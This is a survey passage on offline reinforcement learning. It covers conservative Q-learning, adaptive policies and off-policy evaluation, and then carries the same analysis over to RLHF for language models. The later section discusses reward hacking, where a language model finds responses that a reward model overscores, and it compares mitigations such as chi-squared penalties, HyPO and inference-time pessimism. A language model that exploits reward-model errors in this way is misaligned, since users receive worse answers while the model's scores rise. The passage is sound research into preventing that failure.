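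So the penalty that best keeps a policy near the data does not necessarily give the best policy. Lin and colleagues suspect that a very strong penalty lowers all Q-values and shrinks the differences between good and bad actions. This fits the extreme case, where CQL imitates the data, because cloning succeeds in only 6% of attempts on this task. The gap between 2 and 10 may be partly noise, though, because Lin and colleagues measured success with a single evaluation seed. They also drew the region in a two-dimensional projection of the actions and used the cloned policy as a stand-in for the data.

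One way to reduce the harm from pessimism is to apply it when choosing actions and leave the values alone. Lin and colleagues took candidate actions from a cloned policy and, even with Q-values from plain Q-learning, reached an average success rate of 61.5% on the 30 OGBench tasks, compared with 48% for ordinary IQL. The method still misses actions that the cloned policy rarely produces, which they name as its main limitation.

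### Choosing the degree of caution without a trial

Lin and colleagues know that α = 10 worked best because they ran every policy in the simulator, but a hospital would have to choose α using its records.

Comparing errors on held-out data, as one would in supervised learning, is an unreliable way to choose α, the weight on CQL's penalty. The penalty deliberately moves Q-values away from their backup targets, so comparing Bellman errors tends to favour a small α, even if a larger one would give a better policy. Comparing the values that each candidate Q-function predicts for its own policy is no better, because it favours the candidate that overestimates most.

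The comparison can fail even with two fixed value functions, one of which is exactly right. In the earlier example, a state leads with equal probability to an outcome worth 100 or one worth 0. Half the records start in this state and a quarter start in each outcome.

| Candidate | Value of the first state | Value of the good outcome | Value of the bad outcome | Average squared error on the records |
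|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 100 | 0 | 1,250 |
| Wrong | 50 | 75 | 25 | 625 |

The correct function has twice the error of the wrong one because outcomes vary by chance, and testing on more held-back records would only make the wrong choice more certain. To subtract this variance, we again need a function class that contains the backups of both candidates. Foster and colleagues' proof used only two candidates, so it rules out a general substitute.

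*Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* offers a partial solution. Its algorithm takes two candidate value functions at a time, groups state-action pairs so that each candidate is nearly constant within a group, and checks each candidate against backups averaged within the groups. This works if one candidate is correct, but it requires the stricter form of coverage described earlier.

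A user can also skip the value functions and evaluate the finished policies, which is called *off-policy evaluation*. Jiang and Xie point out that importance sampling would let the user proceed as in supervised learning, by estimating the value of every candidate policy, choosing the best, and checking it on held-out trajectories. Importance sampling does not require the recorded states to contain all relevant information.

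Task length is again the obstacle. If no action is more than 5% likelier under the new policy than under the old one, the largest possible importance weight is about 1.5 over an eight-day hospital stay but about 10<sup>21</sup> over the 1,000 steps of a Hopper episode. Off-policy evaluation is therefore most useful for short tasks and for policies that stay close to existing practice. It is least reliable for policies that depart most from existing practice, which a user would need to assess to find out whether less pessimism helps. Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the exponential growth, but it requires Bellman completeness and has its own network and training settings to choose.

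Researchers rarely face this difficulty in published experiments. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) tuned two settings per dataset by running the policies in the true environment. They call this common practice and say the methods they compare against were tuned the same way.

Lin and colleagues' best result has a similar weakness. For each task, they picked whichever of six proposal counts gave the highest success rate, so the 68% average for cloned proposals with IQL's Q-values partly reflects taking the best of six scores. Ordinary IQL uses a single action, so it has no proposal count to tune.

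A user may not need many trials, since three were enough for ReBRAC to overtake IQL on D4RL. If even three are too many, the user can still watch the Q-values of recorded actions for signs of divergence, as Kumar and colleagues did with CQL. Ni and colleagues suggest testing candidates in a set of learned models of the environment, but leave this to future work.

### A slump when online training begins

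A robot company might use offline learning only to get a decent policy, and then let the robot improve it through practice. With CQL, performance often drops when practice begins, before it improves.

The drop comes from the scale of the Q-values. Suppose the policy has learned a good action worth 80, but CQL estimates it at 20. An unfamiliar action is worth 40, and CQL estimates it at 10. The ranking is correct, so the policy starts well. Then the robot tries the unfamiliar action, and the new experience raises that action's estimate toward 40. The unfamiliar action now looks twice as good as the action worth 80, so the policy switches to it and performance halves. The policy recovers only when further training has raised the estimate of the good action too.

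Nakamoto and colleagues set out to prevent this in *Cal-QL* (2023). They call a value function *calibrated* if the value it gives the learned policy is at least the true value of some reference policy, usually the behaviour policy. They get this property by changing one term in CQL's penalty:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[\max\{Q(s,a),\,V^{\mu}(s)\}\big]-\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

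Here *V*<sup>μ</sup>(*s*) is the value of the reference policy μ, which the program can estimate from the discounted rewards that followed state *s* in the data. While a Q-value is above *V*<sup>μ</sup>(*s*), the term pushes it down, as in CQL. Once the Q-value falls below *V*<sup>μ</sup>(*s*), the maximum no longer depends on it, so the term stops pushing it down.

Suppose the behaviour policy in the example is worth 60. The good action's estimate now stays at about 60 or more. If the robot tries the action worth 40, the result falls below that estimate, so the policy does not switch. The policy could still switch from the action worth 80 to one worth 70, but the robot would still do better than the behaviour policy.

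Nakamoto and colleagues report that Cal-QL beat the best earlier methods on nine of 11 tasks that combined offline learning with later online fine-tuning. It adds one line of code to an existing CQL implementation, but it needs a usable estimate of *V*<sup>μ</sup>. If outcomes are very random, a single recorded return is a poor estimate, and if the dataset consists of separate transitions, there are no returns to use.

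The alternative is to skip the pessimistic phase, train online from scratch, and mix the offline data into the training data. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, consider this reasonable where online data is easy to collect and abundant. Where online data is scarce, they think the offline phase still matters, but they object to how pessimistic methods use it.

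One objection concerns exploration, which calibrated values alone do not fix. If offline training has reduced the probability of a useful action to nearly zero, the robot will hardly ever try it, so online training can rarely reinforce it. This objection comes from a position paper that illustrates the shrinking range of actions with a sketch rather than measured data. The size of the effect would depend on how much the online algorithm explores.

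### Policies that learn after deployment

Using a policy produces new evidence, even without further training. Nearly all the policies discussed so far make no use of that evidence, because they choose each action from the current state alone.

*Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay et al., 2022) illustrates the consequence with a room that has four doors, one of which is unlocked. A picture indicates which door to use, but the agent has learned to read such pictures from limited data. If it misreads one, it walks to a locked door and pulls. The state has not changed, so it keeps pulling until the episode ends. The agent needs to remember that the door was locked, and a more pessimistic estimate of each door's value would not help.

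Ghosh and colleagues derive this kind of memory from a Bayesian objective. Many environments may be consistent with the same dataset 𝒟. Instead of preparing for the worst of them, the learner gives each environment *M* a probability and maximises the average return:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{M\sim P(M|\mathcal D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

The policy π may depend on everything the agent has observed since the start of the episode. The agent does not know which environment it is in, but its observations gradually narrow down the possibilities. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy for this objective generally needs to remember past observations, and that in some problems every policy without memory does far worse.

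A two-armed bandit shows where the gain comes from. The first arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. The second arm, which does not appear in the data, gives a reward of 1 with probability either 0.2 or 0.8, and the agent considers both values equally likely. The agent has 100 turns.

| Strategy | Expected total if the unknown arm is bad | Expected total if it is good | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
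| Always the known arm | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always the unknown arm | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| Try the unknown arm ten times, keep it after five or more successes | 46 | 80 | 63 |

Averaging over environments doesn't help if the strategy is fixed. The adaptive strategy loses 4 points in the bad case and gains 30 in the good one. Ni and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained agents for a 100-turn bandit with one unrecorded arm. An agent with a strong uncertainty penalty chose the known arm every time. The adaptive agent did slightly worse than that when the unrecorded arm was worse, and clearly better when it was better.

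### How well adaptation works

Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm, APE-V, trains a group of value functions, each of which represents one possible environment. All start the episode with equal weight. After each step, the algorithm reduces the weight of those that fitted the step badly:

$$b_k\;\leftarrow\;\frac{1}{Z}\,b_k\,\exp\!\Big(-\big[Q_k(s,a)-r-\gamma Q_k(s',a')\big]^2\Big)$$

Here *b<sub>k</sub>* is the weight of value function *k*, and *Z* rescales the weights so they add up to 1. The policy takes the weights as an input, so its behaviour changes with them.

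In the room with four doors, APE-V often got out even if only one value function in the group was right about the picture. A pessimistic policy based on the same kind of group did poorly in such cases, because a single wrong value function could lower the estimated value of the right door. APE-V also learned to try nearby doors before distant ones, which reduces the distance travelled.

The gains were smaller on other tasks. After training on 200 mazes, APE-V solved 31% of new ones, compared with 23% for a pessimistic version and 24% for a version without a group of value functions. With 1,000 training mazes, the figures were 79%, 75% and 75%, with standard deviations of about 4 points. On D4RL's walking robots, APE-V usually scored only a few points above the pessimistic method it was built on. Ghosh and colleagues think these datasets seldom leave a policy several clearly different possibilities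 to adapt between.

Ni and colleagues' algorithm, NEUBAY, removes the penalty for uncertainty. It trains 100 networks to predict the next state and reward, then picks one to simulate each trajectory from start to finish. The policy has a memory and learns to infer which network is in use from what has happened so far in the trajectory.

Without a penalty, overestimated Q-values become a problem again. NEUBAY counters this with long simulations, often of 64 to 512 steps. A simulated trajectory ends with a Q-value for its last state, and discounting shrinks any error in that value. With γ = 0.99, 95% of the error remains after five steps but only 8% after 256. The simulation stops when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere on the recorded data, so NEUBAY still limits how far it relies on its models.

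On D4RL's walking tasks, NEUBAY averaged 80.1, against 83.6 for the best pessimistic method. In the mazes it scored 28.8, against 64.9 for the best pessimistic method that also learns a model. It had the highest average score on seven of 33 datasets. Ni and colleagues sorted the datasets by type. NEUBAY was among the best methods on five of the 11 with poor behaviour and five of the seven with mediocre behaviour but moderate coverage, but on only three of the 15 with mediocre behaviour and narrow coverage.

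They also restored the penalty at several strengths and, in a separate test, removed the policy's memory. NeoRL is a second benchmark with the same walking robots but narrower data. The averages leave out the hand and maze datasets on which NEUBAY scored zero.

| Datasets | No penalty | Weight 0.04 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 | No penalty, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, walking and running (12) | 80 | 80 | 73 | 57 | 76 |
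| NeoRL, walking and running (9) | 65 | 62 | 58 | 43 | 67 |
| Robotic hand (3) | 42 | 34 | 38 | 34 | 36 |
| Mazes (4) | 43 | 5 | 4 | 12 | 1 |

Heavy pessimism clearly lowers the average score here, although the comparison favours the version without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for it. Some datasets are large exceptions. On medium data for Hopper, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. The datasets that benefited most each needed a different weight, so the problem of choosing the weight without a trial remains.

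In the last column, removing NEUBAY's memory severely lowers its scores in the mazes, but it lowers the score by only four points on D4RL's walking tasks and slightly raises the NeoRL average. This is evidence against the theory that adaptation is the main source of NEUBAY's success. On the walking robots, most of its performance must come from something else, such as the long simulations. These benchmarks are also a weak test of adaptation, because the policy faces the same environment that produced the data. The 2026 position paper proposes scoring policies over several episodes in a range of environments, so that improvement counts toward the score.

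### When a single mistake is costly

An adaptive policy benefits from a mistake only if it can recover from it. Pulling a locked door wastes a few seconds. If a policy gives a patient 400 milligrams of a diuretic to test the effect, the patient may be harmed before the policy can correct the mistake. Later patients might benefit, but the hospital would be experimenting on people.

The Bayesian objective takes such risks into account if the probabilities are right. Suppose an unrecorded treatment gains 10 points in 99% of cases and loses 2,000 in the rest. Its expected value is about −10, so a Bayesian learner would avoid it. But NEUBAY's probabilities come from 100 equally weighted networks. If none of them predicts the large loss, that loss gets a probability of zero and the treatment's estimated value is 10 points. The training data can't correct this error because it contains no records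 of the treatment.

A learner that assumes the worst about unrecorded actions does not need an estimate of how likely they are to cause a disaster. This is the strongest argument for pessimism in medicine. It does not apply to penalties based on disagreement between networks, because the networks can all fail to predict the same disaster.

Ni and colleagues themselves advise putting uncertainty penalties back where safety matters most. Their position paper also accepts moderate pessimism and argues that a policy can adapt while remaining averse to risk. For example, a hospital could let a policy adjust the dose between 20 and 80 milligrams based on the patient's response, and still rule out 400 milligrams.

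## Do the same conditions govern language models trained on fixed preference data?

Developers often train language models on a fixed set of human judgements, and the trained model can produce responses unlike any that people judged. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. Developers train a *reward model*, usually a neural network, to predict which response people prefer, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This second stage starts from a *reference model*, which usually generated the responses that people compared.

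| Offline reinforcement learning | Preference training |
|---|---|
| State | Prompt |
| Action | Whole response |
| Behaviour policy | Reference model |
| Recorded reward | Which of two responses a person preferred |
| Learned Q-value | Reward model's score |
| Extrapolation error | Wrong score for a response unlike the compared ones |

As the language model moves away from the reference model, its scores can keep rising while its responses get worse. Researchers call this *reward hacking* or overoptimisation. As with the 400-milligram dose, this often happens because training pushes the model towards high-scoring responses, and it finds them where the reward model has no data.

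The analogy is inexact in a few ways. Theorists usually treat a whole response as one action, so the task lasts a single step. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, consider this reasonable because the transitions are known, since adding a word to a text always produces the same longer text. A single-step task has no Bellman backups, so an error in one score cannot spread to others, and the theory does not need Bellman completeness.

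Developers can also compute the exact probability that their behaviour policy, a language model, gives to any response, whereas a hospital has to estimate how likely its clinicians were to choose each treatment. Because reward models usually start from a pretrained language model, they may score unfamiliar responses more accurately than a Q-network estimates the value of unfamiliar movements, though this isn't guaranteed.

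Developers can sample as many new responses as they like and score them with the reward model, but these scores contain no new human judgements. Collecting new judgements reduces overoptimisation, as Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) note in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, but it is often too expensive.

### One lucky comparison

Most of the theory assumes the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the chance that people prefer response *a* to response *b* depends on the difference between their rewards:

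$$P(a\text{ beats }b)=\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}}$$

A response whose reward is 1 higher than another's wins 73% of their comparisons. Suppose response A beat B in 731 of 1,000 comparisons, and C beat B in the only comparison that included C. The best-fitting reward for A is 1 above B's. The best-fitting reward for C is as high as the reward model allows, because raising it always makes C's single win more likely. A greedy learner therefore picks C. If C is only as good as B, this mistake happens half the time, and more comparisons of A with B do not prevent it.

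Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that such failures can persist however large the dataset is. In their example with four responses, the greedy policy under the best-fitting reward loses at least 0.1 on average for any number of comparisons *n* above one. A pessimistic policy's loss in the same problem shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*.

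Their pessimistic method assumes that rewards are linear in *d* known features φ. Like Xie and colleagues' method, it rates each policy by its worst case, here among the reward functions that are close to the best-fitting one on the compared pairs. If the comparisons are informative about every feature direction that matters, the loss is at most of the order of

$$\frac1\gamma\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\;\Big\|\Sigma_D^{-1/2}\big(\mathbb E[\phi(s,\pi^*(s))]-v\big)\Big\|$$

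where δ is again the chance of failure. The last factor measures how well the data cover the best policy π\*, and no other policy's coverage enters. Σ<sub>D</sub> is built from the *differences* between the features of compared responses, since comparisons contain no information about anything that both responses share. If every compared email was equally polite, the data cannot show what politeness is worth. The vector *v* removes such shared features from the coverage requirement, and Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. The factor γ shrinks rapidly as the possible differences in reward grow. When one response nearly always wins, the result reveals little about how much better it is.

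Zhu and colleagues caution that their method may be hard to implement directly with a neural reward model. They suggest approximations such as CQL and consider the usual penalty for diverging from the reference model another way to introduce pessimism. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a penalty that resembles PEVI's margin but uses responses from the pre-RLHF model instead of the recorded data.

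### Why the usual KL penalty is weak

In standard RLHF, the language model π maximises

$$\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r(x,a)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where *r̂* is the reward model's score for response *a* to prompt *x*, and β is the weight of the penalty. The KL divergence averages the *logarithm* of the ratio between new and reference probabilities, so it grows slowly even when the ratio is enormous.

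Suppose training moves half of the probability onto a response that the reference model would give once in a million times, and scales everything else down by half. The KL divergence is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.000001}+0.5\ln 0.5\approx 6.2$$

The chi-squared distance, which CQL's penalty also uses, averages the ratio itself and is about 250,000. With β = 0.05, a common setting, the KL penalty subtracts only 0.31 points from the reward. The move increases the penalized reward if the rare response's reward-model score is more than 0.62 above the others.

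The chi-squared distance is the more relevant number because it limits how much the reward model's errors can grow. If the reward model's average squared error on the reference model's responses is ε², then its average error on the new policy's responses is at most

$$\sqrt{C_\pi\,\varepsilon^2},\qquad C_\pi=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|x)}\Big]$$

This *C*<sub>π</sub> is an averaged form of the concentrability coefficient and equals the chi-squared distance plus one. Suppose the reward model is wrong by 1 on the rare response and exactly right on all others. Then ε² is one in a million, too small for any ordinary test to detect. Under the new policy the average error is 0.5, which matches the formula's value of √(250,000 × 0.000001).

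If the rare response scores 1 and all others score 0, the best policy under the KL penalty with β = 0.05 gives the rare response a probability of 99.8%. Under the penalty that Huang and colleagues propose, the best policy would give it a probability of about 18 in a million.

### Changing one line of DPO

Their method, χPO (chi-squared preference optimisation), modifies *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a popular way of training on comparisons without a separate reward model. For the best policy under the KL penalty, a response's reward equals β log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. That term cancels when two responses are compared, so DPO can substitute β log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) for the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula and fit the policy directly.

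χPO replaces the logarithm with another function of the ratio:

$$\max_\pi\sum\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}\big[\beta\phi(z_+)-\beta\phi(z_-)\big]\Big),\qquad \phi(z)=z+\log z$$

Here *z*<sub>+</sub> and *z*<sub>−</sub> are the ratios π/π<sub>ref</sub> for the preferred and the rejected response, and φ now stands for this function. σ turns a reward difference into a probability of winning, and the clip limits extreme differences. The *z* term in φ comes from the chi-squared penalty and makes the method pessimistic. The logarithm remains because a pure chi-squared penalty can set some probabilities to exactly zero, which makes the substitution invalid.

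With the best choice of β, Huang and colleagues prove that the loss against a policy π\* is at most of the order of

$$V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where *R*<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible reward, *V*<sub>max</sub> limits the reward differences that the candidate policies imply, and |Π| is the number of candidates. This is a single-policy guarantee. It requires the candidates to include the best policy under the combined penalty. Nobody knows how to find the best β from the data, so the problem of choosing the degree of caution returns. A default β works for every π\* at once, but the bound then contains *C* instead of √*C*.

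In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a common response with a reward of ½ makes up half of the reference model's output. Two rare responses each appear on average once in 2*n* outputs, where *n* is the number of comparisons in the data. One rare response has a reward of 1, and the other has a reward of 0, like all the remaining responses. With *n* = 1,000, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, so the learner has to guess which one is better. If it guesses wrong, DPO with β = 0.05 gives the worthless response 96% of the probability, while χPO with the same β gives it 0.5%. A larger β helps DPO here, but even at β = 0.15 its expected reward falls short of the common response's by about ten times as much as χPO's does at β = 0.05. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate example to show that DPO can fail at every β.

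χPO was tested on summarising Reddit posts with Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters. GPT-4o judged whether the summaries beat a baseline, and each win rate is an average over three random seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
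| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting (first row), the difference is within the noise. χPO's advantage appears when training runs too long or the penalty is too weak, so it mainly reduces the harm from bad settings. This helps people who cannot test many settings, but the evidence comes from one task and a small model.

The guarantee also depends on the Bradley–Terry model, which rules out cyclic preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Without that assumption, the natural goal is a policy that no other policy beats. Huang and colleagues prove that covering one such policy is not enough for any algorithm, however many comparisons it has. Showing that a response is unbeaten requires information about how it would do against responses outside the data.

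### Offline training and fresh responses

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs all-policy coverage because it never samples from the model it is training. Its loss for a pair of responses depends on the model's probabilities only through their ratio. If training halves both probabilities and shifts the difference to a third response outside the preference data, the loss does not change.

DPO can fail even if training also makes the reward that its policy implies for each compared response nearly correct. Suppose the reference model gives two equally good responses with probability ½ each and never gives a third. If both implied rewards are just 0.01 too low, then with β = 0.05 the trained policy gives the first two responses a total probability of 82% and the third gets the other 18%.

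RLHF with fresh samples would detect this, because it applies the KL penalty to the model's current outputs. For this kind of training, Song and colleagues require the data to cover only policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, provided that the reward model's scores are bounded. This condition is weaker but can still be demanding, because policies with a small KL divergence from the reference model can still have very large probability ratios to it. Song and colleagues conjecture that the KL penalty cannot achieve a single-policy guarantee.

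They also expected other offline methods similar to DPO to share its weakness. χPO, published a month later, avoids this weakness by assuming that no candidate policy multiplies any response's probability by too large a factor.

Song and colleagues' remedy, HyPO, keeps DPO's loss and adds a KL penalty on fresh responses, which need no labels. On the Reddit task, HyPO had a win rate of 46% compared with DPO's 42% using a 1.4-billion-parameter model, and 51% compared with 44% using a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Its KL divergence was 40% lower with the smaller model and 29% lower with the larger one. HyPO still had a lower win rate than published results for PPO, a standard method for full RLHF. With Llama-3-8B, HyPO scored 30.7% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% for the original model. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, HyPO only matched the original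 model, and DPO scored below it.

### Theorems that need no pessimism

Some recent results seem to contradict the case for pessimism. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that a learner can use its reward estimates as they are. The proof works because the best policy under a KL penalty never multiplies a response's probability by more than a bounded factor.

The objective in these theorems includes the KL penalty, so they do not guarantee that the reward alone is high. The bounded factor can also be as large as *e*<sup>20</sup>, about 485 million, if rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.05. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) reports that without pessimism, the known guarantees for the usual KL penalty either assume all-policy coverage or have bounds that grow exponentially with 1/β.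 With lower confidence bounds, single-policy coverage is enough and the bound grows only polynomially.

With some stronger penalties, a greedy learner needs neither pessimistic reward estimates nor a coverage condition. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves this for a class of penalties that includes the chi-squared distance. This result, too, holds only if the penalty is part of the goal.

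### Choosing the best of N responses

Developers can also use a reward model without training the language model further. In *best-of-N sampling*, the language model writes *N* responses and the program returns the one the reward model scores highest. A larger *N* produces more good responses, but also more responses that the reward model scores too highly, just as more proposals did in BCQ.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the loss against a policy with average ratio *C*. For rewards between 0 and 1, and without logarithms and constants, the bound is

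$$\frac{C}{N}+\varepsilon\sqrt N$$

where ε² is again the reward model's average squared error on the reference model's responses. With *C* = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.2 at *N* = 100, 0.33 at 1,000 and 1 at 10,000. They also prove that no method can guarantee a loss below ¼√*C* ε, however many responses it samples. In this example √*C* ε is 0.03, and best-of-N cannot generally reach that rate, even with the ideal *N*. It can if the *largest* ratio between the two policies' probabilities is small, which is a stricter form of coverage.

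Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, samples from the best policy under a chi-squared penalty. It gives each response a weight of

$$w(a)=\max\Big\{0,\;\frac{\hat r(x,a)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big\}$$

and sets λ so that the weights of the *N* samples average 1. Then it goes through a new set of samples and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, until one is accepted. If nine samples in ten score 0.5, the tenth scores 1 and β is 0.5, then λ is 0.05 and the weights are 0.9 and 1.9. The program returns a top-scoring response about 19% of the time, whereas best-of-N would always return one.

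With β = 0.05, no response can become more than about 21 times as likely as under the reference model. A flawed response that the reference model writes one time in a thousand therefore has at most about a 2% chance of being selected, however large *N* is. With the right β, the method's loss matches the lower bound up to a constant. In tests on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as *N* grew, while the pessimistic method's accuracy did not decline.

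### Penalising individual responses

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) call that method, which Block helped develop, too conservative. They object that it treats all unusual responses alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. They instead train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network's prediction error tends to be larger on unusual responses, and they subtract a multiple of it from the score.

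They generated up to 512 responses per problem with Llama-3.2-3B and trained the small network only on GSM8K. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best *N* and at *N* = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |
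| Reward minus penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty adds almost 10 points at *N* = 512. On the other two benchmarks, combining the penalty with the reward model's score also beats using the reward model alone, but results still get worse as *N* grows. Selecting by the penalty alone, which ignores the reward model's scores and picks the most typical response, works better. On unfamiliar tasks, then, much of the improvement comes from relying less on a poor reward model. The features also matter, since accuracy on GSM8K at *N* = 512 never exceeded 75% when the small network learned to predict a random network's outputs instead.

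Another approach is to train an ensemble of reward models and combine their scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes using the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier study whose title states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

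Reward models can share a mistake, as Q-networks can. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on incorrect answers to maths questions. The models should score an incorrect answer higher when it expresses uncertainty, but they did so in only 0.7% to 27% of cases. An ensemble of these five would mostly score the overconfident answer higher, so disagreement between them would give little warning of the mistake.

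### When the labels are wrong

Pessimism protects against missing data, but preference labels can also be wrong where data are plentiful. Suppose raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one in 60% of 10,000 comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model then estimates the wrong answer's reward as 0.41 higher, with a standard error of 0.02. The wrong answer still has the higher reward after subtracting two standard errors from this difference, and more comparisons from the same raters would only shrink the standard error.

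A chi-squared penalty does not help either if the reference model often writes such answers, because the policy can then favour them without moving far from that model. The guarantees in this section all rely on people's choices as evidence of the true reward, so they only guarantee a policy that raters like.

Random labelling errors do less harm than systematic ones. If one label in ten is flipped at random, the better response still wins most comparisons, and more data make the ranking clearer. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, identify response length and style as sources of systematic bias. They try to suppress these biases by building the reward from a few separate factors, and report less overoptimisation.

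A learned reward can fit the comparisons well even if the labels are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats reward hacking as a case of model misspecification, in which the fitted reward differs from what people value. Detecting this mismatch takes evidence from outside the dataset, such as experts checking a sample of the answers raters preferred.
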